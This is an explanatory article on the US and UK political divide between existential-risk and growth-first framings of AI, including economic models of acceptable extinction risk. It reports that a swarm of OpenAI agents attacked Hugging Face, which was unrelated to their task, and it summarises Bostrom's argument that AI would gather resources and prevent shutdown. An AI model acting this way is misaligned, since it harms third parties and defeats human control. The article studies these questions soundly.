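# Existential risk or economic growth: the political divide over AI policy

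## The two framings and where they came from

Politicians often disagree about what kind of issue artificial intelligence (AI) is before they disagree about any particular rule. Under the existential-risk framing, advanced AI could cause human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, and governments must prevent this. Under the growth-first framing, AI is a source of prosperity and national strength, and the main dangers are delay and regulation. The dispute is loudest in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, but it has also shaped British policy and a series of international summits.

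Two statements made two days apart in September 2026 show how far the framings can diverge. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on his industry to slow down for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because AI systems increasingly help to build their own successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside every leading company, agreed limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments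 as far as possible. This "pacing" would give companies time to make each model safe and outsiders time to check, without halting the training of new models.

President Donald Trump posted that AI "destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX". *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he also wrote that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centers, and that the one guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He had been milder the day before, when he told reporters in Ireland that "we can put guardrails", but that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026).

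Trump's tone softened again over the autumn. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page voluntary accord at the White House. Zachary Basu's Axios report *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) described its terms as outside evaluators, independent board oversight and, above all, self-policing. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). In November he told CBS "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not put the country in "a deep second position" behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026).

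Then, on 19 November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI is "almost completely good" but has "some bad elements" that need careful management. Accounts of his next sentence differ by one word. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House pool reports, has him opposing "any form of robust regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) has "globalist regulation". Opposition to robust regulation would cover American law too, while opposition to globalist regulation would cover only international schemes. On either reading, Trump's remedy had hardly changed since September, although he now described the danger quite differently. None of these steps put a binding limit on an AI company.

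### What each framing contains

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that selects which facts matter and who should act. The political scientist Robert Entman wrote in an influential 1993 article that frames define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. In AI policy, people argue about who should carry out the remedy at least as much as about the moral judgement, so the table lists the actor instead of the moral judgement.

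| | Existential-risk framing | Growth-first framing |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Humans could lose control of systems more capable than they are, or someone could use such systems for mass harm | A country that delays loses growth, medical cures and its lead over rivals |
| Cause | Companies and states race each other, and safety methods lag behind capabilities | Premature rules, exaggerated fears, and large firms that want regulation to hold back competitors |
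| Remedy | Mandatory testing, limits on the pace of development, or a halt | Fewer rules and faster building of data centers, chip factories and power plants |
| Who should act | Governments, through binding law and international agreement | Companies and investors, with the state clearing their way |

The argument in Washington stalled over the last row in September. As *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) summarizes it, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, answered Amodei that if the labs think the technology is moving too fast, they can slow themselves down without using the government to slow their competitors. Amodei had committed Anthropic to taking his first step alone. He argues that government is needed because the second step only works across the whole industry, and some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without the state's support.

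Supporters of each framing also explain why the other side believes what it does. Sacks attributes the alarm to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the September backlash was a coordinated operation tied to the election season (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, describing the companies as being in a "blind race to build a death machine first". Explanations like these make the disagreement hard to settle with new evidence. For example, when the head of a leading AI company warns about his own product, one side treats the warning as insider testimony and the other as a lobbying strategy.

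### Where the existential-risk framing came from

The worry is much older than the current technology. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine able to design better machines would start a runaway series of improvements. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the subject its vocabulary. In a 2002 paper he defined existential risks as those that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* set out the argument that most later advocates have used. He argued that a system can be highly intelligent and still have almost any goal, and that whatever its goal, it will usually do better by gathering resources and preventing people from switching it off. A superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, could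 therefore be lethal without malice if its goals differed even somewhat from human ones.

For most of the next decade this was a topic for philosophers, a few nonprofits and some AI researchers. It reached general politics in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed it. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that the world should treat reducing the danger of extinction from AI as "a global priority", as it does with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contained no proposal, which helps explain why Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI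 and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were willing to sign it.

The difference between the two texts matters because people who agree about the danger can disagree about the remedy. Amodei wrote in 2026 that a pause made little sense in 2023, since the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling stronger ones. He compared studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He had taken the risk seriously for years, but came to support slowing down because the models changed.

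Governments took up the theme that November. At Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in a declaration that acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration was the high point of the existential-risk framing in official language, at least until the alarms of 2026.

### Where the growth-first framing came from

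The belief that technology drives prosperity is much older than AI. The version that now matters in AI policy developed partly as a reply to the people described above, and is often rude about them. Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", began online in 2022. Its name is a play on effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good with limited resources, whose members had funded and staffed work on AI risk. The best-known founder of e/acc, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posted as "Beff Jezos". He and his fellow posters drew on thermodynamics to argue that life and civilization grow by capturing and using ever more energy, that intelligence speeds this up, and that attempts to hold it back are futile and harmful.

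Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, brought these ideas to a wider audience and gave them a more conventional economic basis in October 2023, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" holds that "everything good is downstream of growth", that more technology can solve any material problem, and that markets reveal what people need better than any planner can. He listed as enemies existential risk and the precautionary principle, the rule that a serious possible harm justifies restrictions even before the harm is proven. He also argued that slowing AI will cause deaths that faster development would have prevented.

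That last point is the manifesto's best, because it shows that growth-first advocates are not necessarily putting money ahead of lives. Amodei makes the same point. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He disagrees with Andreessen about whether delaying AI by a year or two would improve safety enough to justify the harm done by waiting.

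The growth-first framing became American policy in 2025. At the Paris summit that February, Vice President JD Vance told the assembled governments that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. He also advised suspicion whenever a large established company asks for safety rules, since the rules may serve the company. Trump expressed a cruder version of this suspicion in September 2026, asking on social media when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

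### How official language moved

The names and agendas of the international summits reflect the change. Britain called the Bletchley meeting the AI Safety Summit. In Seoul in May 2024, governments added innovation and inclusivity to safety on the agenda. France held the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, where the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement. India called its February 2026 meeting in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit and organized it around people, planet and progress.

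Three days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, which dated from the time of the Bletchley summit, the AI Security Institute. Ministers said that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as help with chemical and biological weapons or cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), the philosopher Ninell Oldenburg and the governance scholar Gleb Papyshev examined documents the institute produced under its new name. They found that frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) and catastrophic risks were still at the center of its work, alongside nearer-term topics. Commentators often cite the renaming as a retreat from concern about catastrophe, but this evidence suggests otherwise. A few months later, the United States changed its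 own institute's name more thoroughly, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Names are weak evidence of what officials do, but better evidence of what they want people to associate with AI. The most recent example is an order Trump signed on the day of the White House accord, which told the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. Bostrom had made that word famous as the name of a danger, and the American government now uses it as a brand for an industrial boom.

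### A third position

Many critics of the AI industry accept neither account. Under the present-harms framing, AI already causes harms such as bias, job loss and injury to children, and it concentrates corporate power. A prominent example of these critics is the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded in 2021. Its researchers want the communities that technology affects to help decide what gets built, and they insist on a right to refuse harmful systems even when they are technically feasible. Gebru and several co-authors criticized the 2023 pause letter within days, arguing that talk of future superintelligence draws attention away from the companies doing damage today.

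People who hold this view often want regulation, so they can vote with the existential-risk side while distrusting its leading figures. Dave Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a response to Amodei's essay, is typical. Karpf agreed that a commercial race makes harm more likely and that government rules can change companies' incentives. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he objected to letting the industry regulate itself. On who should act, he is further from Sacks than Amodei is.

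### Do the camps share a belief in inevitability?

Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that the three positions have more in common than their supporters would like. They compared one manifesto-style text from each: *The Problem*, a 2025 statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence; Andreessen's manifesto; and DAIR's research philosophy. They examined how each text describes the future, society and science, and how much room it leaves for human choice. They found that all three present the future as fixed unless people adopt the writer's solution. MIRI expects extinction unless there is a global "off switch" for superintelligence. Andreessen sees free markets as the only road to abundance. DAIR expects AI to keep reproducing existing inequalities unless communities organize against it. Oldenburg and Papyshev think that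 this view of the future crowds out more modest policies, such as monitoring AI systems in use and adjusting the rules as evidence comes in.

The argument is useful, but "inevitable" is too strong a word for what Oldenburg and Papyshev found. The predictions in all three texts are conditional. A doctor who says that an infection will kill the patient without antibiotics is not a fatalist, and MIRI would have no reason to campaign for a halt if it thought a halt impossible. The choice of texts also favors the conclusion, since people write manifestos to present stark choices. Less programmatic writers in the same camps sound different. Karpf, for example, writes that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable". The evidence does support a narrower and still interesting claim, that the founding texts of each camp leave little room for partial or adjustable measures. It is unclear whether that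 has affected policy, because Oldenburg and Papyshev see similar assumptions in government documents but say that they cannot tell how the ideas got there.

### Mixed cases

Both framings are ideal types, the sociologist Max Weber's term for deliberately simplified cases used to describe messier real ones. Many people hold parts of both. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican and one of the loudest advocates of beating China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" in September and said guardrails were needed. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally then running for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei's essay had convinced him "we must slow down development".

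Amodei is the hardest to place. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first, but he also proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. As Basu noted, Amodei's company, Anthropic, both laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion in the leaked prospectus for its share sale and warned investors there that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

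## How to weigh faster growth against a chance of extinction

Anyone who buys shares in Anthropic is weighing a possible fortune against a possible catastrophe that would make it worthless. Governments face a similar choice on behalf of everybody, and a few economists and philosophers have tried to calculate how much risk is acceptable. Their limits on the chance of extinction range from 97% to well under 1%. Disagreement about AI explains only part of that range. Much of it comes from how much they think extra wealth is worth to people who already have plenty, how much they value a year of life, and whose lives they count. Two people can therefore agree on how fast AI would make the economy grow and how likely it is to kill everyone, and still disagree about whether to build it.

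### When to switch the machine off

The best-known calculation comes from *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. Jones imagines an AI that society can run for as long as it likes and then switch off. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, so after T years it reaches c = c0·exp(gT), where c0 is consumption today. Each year of use also carries a probability δ of killing everyone, so the chance of surviving all T years is exp(−δT). To keep the algebra simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger from those T years arrive immediately. Humanity chooses T and, if it survives, consumption per person stays at c forever.

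Choosing T means comparing the gain from one more year of growth, g, with the loss from one more year of risk, which is δ times the value of what people stand to lose. Calculating that loss requires putting a value on life. Jones uses v(c), the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. It equals u(c)/(u′(c)·c), where u(c) is the well-being, or utility, that a person gets from consuming c, and u′(c) is the extra utility from consuming slightly more. American policymakers typically value a life at about $10 million. Spread over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left, this comes to $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption of $40,000, so v is about 6 today.

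Running the AI for longer is worthwhile as long as δ·v(c) is smaller than g. As people get richer v rises, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. The time to stop is when

v(c*) = g/δ

where c* is the level of consumption at that point. The size of the population and the rate at which society discounts the future both cancel out, since they scale the gain and the loss equally.

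Suppose that the growth rate g is 10%, five times the American rate of the past 150 years, and that the extinction risk δ is 1%. Then g/δ is 10, and society should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption instead of six. How long this takes depends on how quickly v, the value of a year of life, rises with income, and people who agree about everything else can disagree about that.

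A common assumption is that utility is logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being however rich people already are. If today's consumption counts as 1, then v(c) = 6 + ln c. For v(c) to rise from 6 to 10, ln c must reach 4, so consumption has to rise 55-fold. At 10% growth this takes 40 years, and the accumulated risk of extinction is 1 − exp(−0.4), or 33%. A planner with logarithmic utility would accept that risk for a rise in consumption about three times as large as the rise in American income per person since 1870, which was about 18-fold.

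Economists use the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, to measure how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Logarithmic utility is the case γ = 1. If γ is 2, the formula becomes v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 once people are 57% richer than today. The AI then runs for only four and a half years, at a total extinction risk of 4%. If γ is 3, v(c) reaches 10 once people are 27% richer, and the AI runs for a little over two years, at a total risk of 2%.

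If the annual danger doubles, so that δ is 2%, the ratio g/δ drops to 5. That is below today's v of 6, so the best policy for every one of these values of γ is not to start. Jones describes his two values of δ as "completely made up" and uses them only to illustrate the trade-off. They still show that a small difference in the estimated danger can greatly change the best policy. With logarithmic utility, raising the danger from 1% to 2% a year reduces the best period of use from forty years to none.

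### Why great wealth may not be worth much risk

The planner with γ = 2 is much more cautious because utility in that case has an upper bound. In Jones's calibration, death has a utility of 0, life at today's average American consumption 6, and life with infinite consumption 7. Doubling consumption raises utility to 6.5, and all further growth could add at most another 0.5. Someone who already has six-sevenths of the maximum has little reason to risk it for the last seventh. Logarithmic utility has no upper bound, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount.

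The growth-first case is therefore strongest if the benefits of wealth have no upper limit, while a limit favors the existential-risk side. Most of the evidence economists have suggests there is a limit, since estimates of γ from people's behavior are usually above 1. But these estimates come from ordinary decisions, such as how people spread their spending over time, and nobody has shown that the same value applies to how much risk of human extinction people would or should accept for faster growth.

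The 2023 working paper also contains a second model, which has no off switch. Society decides once whether to adopt advanced AI. If it does, everyone dies immediately with some probability, and otherwise growth rises permanently from 2% to 10% a year. Jones calculates the highest one-time risk at which adoption is still the better choice. He repeats the calculation for an AI that immediately delivers infinite consumption (an economic "singularity"), and for an AI that also halves the death rate.

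| Highest acceptable risk of extinction | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

If γ = 2, someone who would otherwise stay at today's standard of living forever has a utility of 6 and could reach the ceiling of 7, so a risk of up to one in seven is worth taking. But growth of 2% a year would carry people towards the ceiling anyway, and at Jones's discount rate this halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%. The ceiling also means that moving from 10% growth to infinite consumption hardly matters. In Stanford GSB Insights' *What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?* (2024), Jones remarked that growth of 10% a year would be "just as good as a singularity",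 and cautioned that his results are neither predictions nor prescriptions. *American Economic Review: Insights* published his paper, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), later that year.

### Why longer lives change the answer

In the model, halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and, at γ = 2, raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%. Even infinite wealth could not raise the acceptable risk this much, because extra consumption only moves the value of a year of life closer to a ceiling, while a longer life adds whole new years, each worth nearly as much as the last. Jones writes that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units", because both consist of years of life gained or lost.

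Most of the 29% comes from halving the death rate. The planner discounts the future by 1% a year after allowing for births, and people die at a rate of 1% a year, so the value of the future shrinks by 2% a year. Halving the death rate cuts this to 1.5%, which makes the whole future worth a third more. That gain justifies up to a 25% chance of extinction, even if AI adds nothing to economic growth.

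Medicine is therefore a much better argument for speed than prosperity is, at least for countries that are already rich. Andreessen and Amodei both appeal to it. But the argument works only if the cures require the dangerous kind of AI. If narrower, safer systems could halve the death rate, or if ordinary research could do it a little later, we would get most of that benefit without the dangerous kind, so it would add little to the case for speed.

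### A hidden disagreement about the price of life

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, uses a similar planner and finds that it would accept far less risk. The term "p(doom)" is AI researchers' slang for the probability of catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner consider an AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They argue that explosive growth would require people to hand over decisions as well as work, because human managers and politicians would otherwise slow everything down. If they are right, handing over decisions brings both the fastest growth and the danger, so people cannot have that growth while staying in control.

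In the baseline case, a planner who discounts the future at 3% and has risk aversion of 1.5 should accept at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction in exchange for raising growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. The limit is 45% with logarithmic utility (risk aversion of 1) and about 0.001% with risk aversion of 2.

Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts less risk than Jones's, even though they assume much faster growth and, in the baseline, a lower risk aversion than his 2 or 3, both of which should make their planner accept more. The difference arises mainly because they place a higher value on life. Jones chooses his utility function so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, to match the official American figure. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that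 level. With risk aversion of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. Replacing that figure with Jones's six, and changing nothing else, raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

So an assumption that few readers would notice changes the answer by a factor of more than fifty. Jones's figure is also open to dispute. Government agencies use it for policies such as road safety and pollution rules, which change each person's risk of dying by a tiny amount, and applying it to a one-in-three chance of death is a large extrapolation. Still, anyone who cites the 0.28% as a reason to stop is relying on a value of life about seventy times the official one, and should be ready to defend it.

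### Caring more about the future can cut either way

Whether people who care more about future generations should accept less risk depends on what AI offers. If it offers only wealth, and utility has a ceiling, greater patience lowers the acceptable risk. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling, so AI only gets them there sooner. The more patient people are, the less that head start matters compared with the endless future that extinction would wipe out. When Jones lowers the discount rate after births from 1% to −0.45%, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. As the effective rate, which also includes deaths, approaches zero, so does the acceptable risk.

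If AI also halves the death rate, the same cut in the discount rate raises the acceptable risk of extinction from 30% to 91%. Under the lower discount rate, the value of the future shrinks by 0.55% a year without AI and by only 0.05% with it. The future with AI is therefore about eleven times as valuable, which is why the planner accepts such a high risk.

This result comes partly from Jones's assumption that the birth rate stays the same. Longer lives then make the population grow faster forever, so the planner gains extra people as well as extra years of life. Jones uses a simpler case to show that the planner would accept a huge risk even without this faster population growth. In this case, the same number of people are born every year and nobody discounts the future. If everyone lives twice as long, twice as many people are alive at any time, and a planner who adds up everybody's well-being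 would accept a risk of up to 50%. This still relies on the contested moral view that a world with twice as many people is twice as good.

Growiec and Prettner find a similar split for wealth alone. When their planner's discount rate falls from 3% to 0.2%, the acceptable risk of immediate extinction rises from 45% to 88% under logarithmic utility, because the gains from growth never stop accumulating. With risk aversion of 1.5, the same change lowers the acceptable risk from 0.28% to 0.08%. Discounting also gives distant disasters less weight. In their baseline, the planner would accept an AI certain to cause human extinction if this happened at least 196 years after the AI took over.

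### Bostrom's argument for speed

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives the fullest statement of the life-extension argument. Bostrom, who earlier wrote *Superintelligence*, now objects to the popular comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. He thinks it is more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a revolution in medicine everyone alive today will die within decades.

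Bostrom's simplest model compares life expectancies and uses no economics. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that if superintelligence goes well, rejuvenation treatments could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 more years on average. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone, it still lengthens the average life when (1 − x)·1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the assumed gain in lifespan. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, the same formula gives a limit of one in three.

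Developers can delay launching AI instead of launching it now or never. Jones's first paper leaves out this option, though Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk can go no lower. Bostrom's model includes it. With 40 years of life left on average, about 2.5% of people die each year, so delay is worthwhile only while a year of safety work lowers the risk enough to make up for those deaths, which is roughly two percentage points. To justify waiting, safety research has to cut a 20% risk by about a tenth every year, or a 5% risk by more than a third.

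For most combinations of risk and progress, the best delay is a few years or less. Long delays are best only when the initial danger is very high and safety improves slowly but steadily. If the danger is extreme and safety work achieves almost nothing, the best choice is never to launch.

Two refinements can make Bostrom's planner more cautious. The first is discounting the future, which shrinks the value of later centuries, although it can favor haste if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer. The second is accounting for the possibility that people value each additional year less than the one before. Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Bostrom allows for this with a curvature of 0.26, taken from research in health economics, and his conclusions mostly hold. The figure needs more justification than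 he gives, because nobody has had to decide how much they value a nine-hundredth year. If the value of extra years has a ceiling, as the value of extra money seems to, 1,400 years of life cannot justify a risk anywhere near 97%.

Bostrom also argues that safety work will go fastest once researchers can study the actual system, which is close to Amodei's reason for thinking a pause in 2023 made little sense. He summarizes his approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," meaning quick progress to the capability, then a pause of some months or a few years before full deployment. He warns that badly designed pauses could push the work into military programs or less cooperative countries, or become permanent bans. For such reasons, he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

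### Whose lives count

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people who are already alive, as he states in its subtitle. In the online discussion of the paper, he wrote that he would not argue that this is the correct view. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström regards this disclaimer as a way to publish a reckless conclusion without having to answer for it. He objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and what living people want for the world beyond their own long and healthy lives. Someone might give up a small chance of living a thousand years for a normal lifespan in a world that continues.

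In Bostrom's defense, few voters or governments give much weight to people who may be born thousands of years from now. Even if those people count, some risk is still acceptable, because waiting leaves humanity exposed to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk. Still, a few percent is far below 97%, and much of the case for haste depends on leaving future people out.

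A related problem is that Jones's models treat a disaster certain to kill a tenth of the population and a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies as equally bad, since each person's risk is the same. Many people feel that extinction is much worse, and Jones accepts that this could justify lower limits on acceptable risk. Growiec and Prettner give an evolutionary reason for this feeling. A population can replace the individuals it loses but cannot recover from losing everyone, so people may rightly accept risks for themselves that they would refuse for the species. If extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths, every percentage in Jones's table is too high.

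### How much to spend on reducing the risk

So far the choice has been whether and when to build advanced AI. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes advanced AI will arrive and asks what society should pay to make it safer, a possibility his first paper left out. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, which threatened to kill around 0.3% of people. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit the damage. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large.

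Official values of life give a similar result. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than American GDP per person of about $85,000. Spread over two decades, that would be roughly 5% of GDP a year. The right amount also depends on how much spending reduces the risk. In Jones's baseline, the risk of extinction over ten years is 1%, and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

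Because nobody knows the true values, Jones ran ten million simulations with different ones. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, and in about two-thirds of the simulations it was at least 1% (close to $300 billion for the United States). In the remaining third it was mostly zero, because the risk was tiny or money did too little to reduce it. These figures count only the lives of people alive today. Giving some weight to a future population the size of today's would nearly double the baseline figure, to 29.5%.

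Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that democratic governments cannot base their policy on the interests of the distant future, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on catastrophic risks, so voters can agree with them without caring about the distant future.

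Jones admits that the Covid comparison is loose. The pandemic was fairly short, and there is little reason to think 4% of GDP was the right amount to lose. Another way to estimate what people will pay is to look at dangers that threaten everyone. The economist Joshua Gans reports that his colleague Judy Chevalier used society's spending on protection against asteroids to calculate an implied value of life nearer $750,000. In Jones's baseline, a value that low would make the best amount of spending zero. But low spending on asteroids could just as easily mean that governments neglect rare disasters, in which case it is a poor guide to what protection is worth.

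Gans objects that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence at the moment is to slow AI down dramatically. If so, people would have to forgo growth and cures while they wait, and a spending target would not avoid the original dilemma. Whether such a target helps therefore depends on how much a research budget can achieve, and Jones had to guess at that.

Growiec and Prettner get much larger numbers. Even with logarithmic utility, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. To remove a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance fifty years later, the planner would still give up at least 10%. The first figure is less extreme than it sounds because the economy grows by 30% a year, so people would return to their old standard of living in about seven years. Unlike the 0.28%, this result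 does not depend much on the value placed on life, and with Jones's value it would be about 80%. It assumes that the sacrifice removes the danger completely, so it should not be read as a proposed budget.

In these calculations, faster expected growth makes the planner willing to spend more on safety, because there is more to lose. Growth-first advocates who expect AI to bring unprecedented abundance therefore have a stronger reason to fund safety research than people who expect only modest gains from AI.

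### Rich and poor

These headline figures come from a single planner who decides for everyone, but people differ in how much they have to lose. With γ = 2, Jones's formula makes a year of life worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the American average, and 13 years to someone who consumes twice the average. If both were offered his original AI, with 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, the poorer person would use it and the richer one would refuse. At an annual risk of 2%, the average American would refuse too, but the poorer person would still run the AI for more than five years, accepting about a 10% chance of extinction over that time.

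Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion about people whose lives are hard, and about the old and the sick, who cannot wait for safer technology. He notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, even though they are younger on average. If policy should give extra weight to the worst off, this is a reason to move faster. This is uncomfortable for safety advocates in wealthy countries, who may be asking others to wait for things they already have.

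But the argument assumes that the poor would share in the gains. In Jones's model, everyone's consumption grows by 10% a year. If most of the gains went to the owners of AI companies and data centers, poor people would bear the same risk of death for a much smaller benefit. Nobody has asked them, or the rest of the world, to consent to that risk, and Häggström thinks a gamble of this size requires the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

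In these models, the rich have the strongest reason to be careful. Yet the people with the most influence over the decision are among the richest in the world, and they are pressing ahead. Growiec and Prettner suggest that political leaders and the heads of AI companies may be unusually willing to take existential risks, or may feel that competition leaves them no choice. Humanity could then take a risk that the average person would reject.

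## What the two sides believe about the facts

Economists such as Jones can calculate how much extinction risk is worth running for a given amount of growth, but they have to get estimates of the growth and the risk from elsewhere. How much AI will speed up growth and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe are questions of fact. Evidence could in principle settle them, but no experiment can settle how much weight to give future generations. Politicians rarely separate the two kinds of question. A senator who votes against mandatory testing may believe that the danger is tiny, or that it is substantial but worth accepting for earlier cures. An experiment with alarming results should sway a senator who thinks the danger is tiny, but perhaps not one who already accepts a substantial danger.

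### Who expects what

Two factual questions are enough to place most of the positions in the debate.

| | Catastrophe is a serious possibility | Catastrophe is very unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| **AI will transform the economy** | Existential-risk framing: systems able to do most human work could escape human control | Growth-first framing: the same systems will bring abundance, and people will fix problems as they appear |
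| **AI will change the economy slowly** | Worry about misuse and accidents: a fairly ordinary AI could still help build a weapon or break a power grid | "Normal technology": both the boom and the disaster are exaggerated |

The fiercest argument is between people who agree that AI will transform the economy. Amodei and Andreessen, for example, both expect enormous benefits from it. In *AI and the Economy*, the economist Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) describes AI as capital, labor and infrastructure at once, and as potentially one of the century's most important sources of growth. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported that experts gave AI, on average, a 70% chance of mattering at least as much as electricity by 2040, and that 57.5% of them expected its effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive.

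Anyone who expects AI to be this powerful needs a separate reason to think it will stay under control. The Dispatch's *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy* (2024), which argues for "pressing the pedal on progress", borrows one from the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism". He argues that every specific story about the distant future is unlikely, so the story in which AI kills everyone deserves no special attention. This is a fair warning against false precision, but many unlikely routes to disaster can add up to a considerable risk, and a consistent agnostic would have to doubt abundance just as much.

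### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known case against both stories. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to matter a great deal, but only over decades. Companies must first turn new methods into products, people must learn to use those products, and organizations must rearrange their work around them. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Change is slower still in medicine, law and other risky fields, where mistakes can do serious harm and regulators oversee the work.

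Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to catastrophe. They argue that nobody sensible will give an AI control of something important before it has proved reliable at less important things, so a system with bad goals should usually reveal itself while the stakes are low. They also point to defenses that work whatever a model's goals are, such as email filters that can stop AI-written phishing messages. An opinion article in RealClearWorld (2026) similarly concludes that talk of catastrophe forces a false choice between ruin and salvation and hinders rules written for particular industries.

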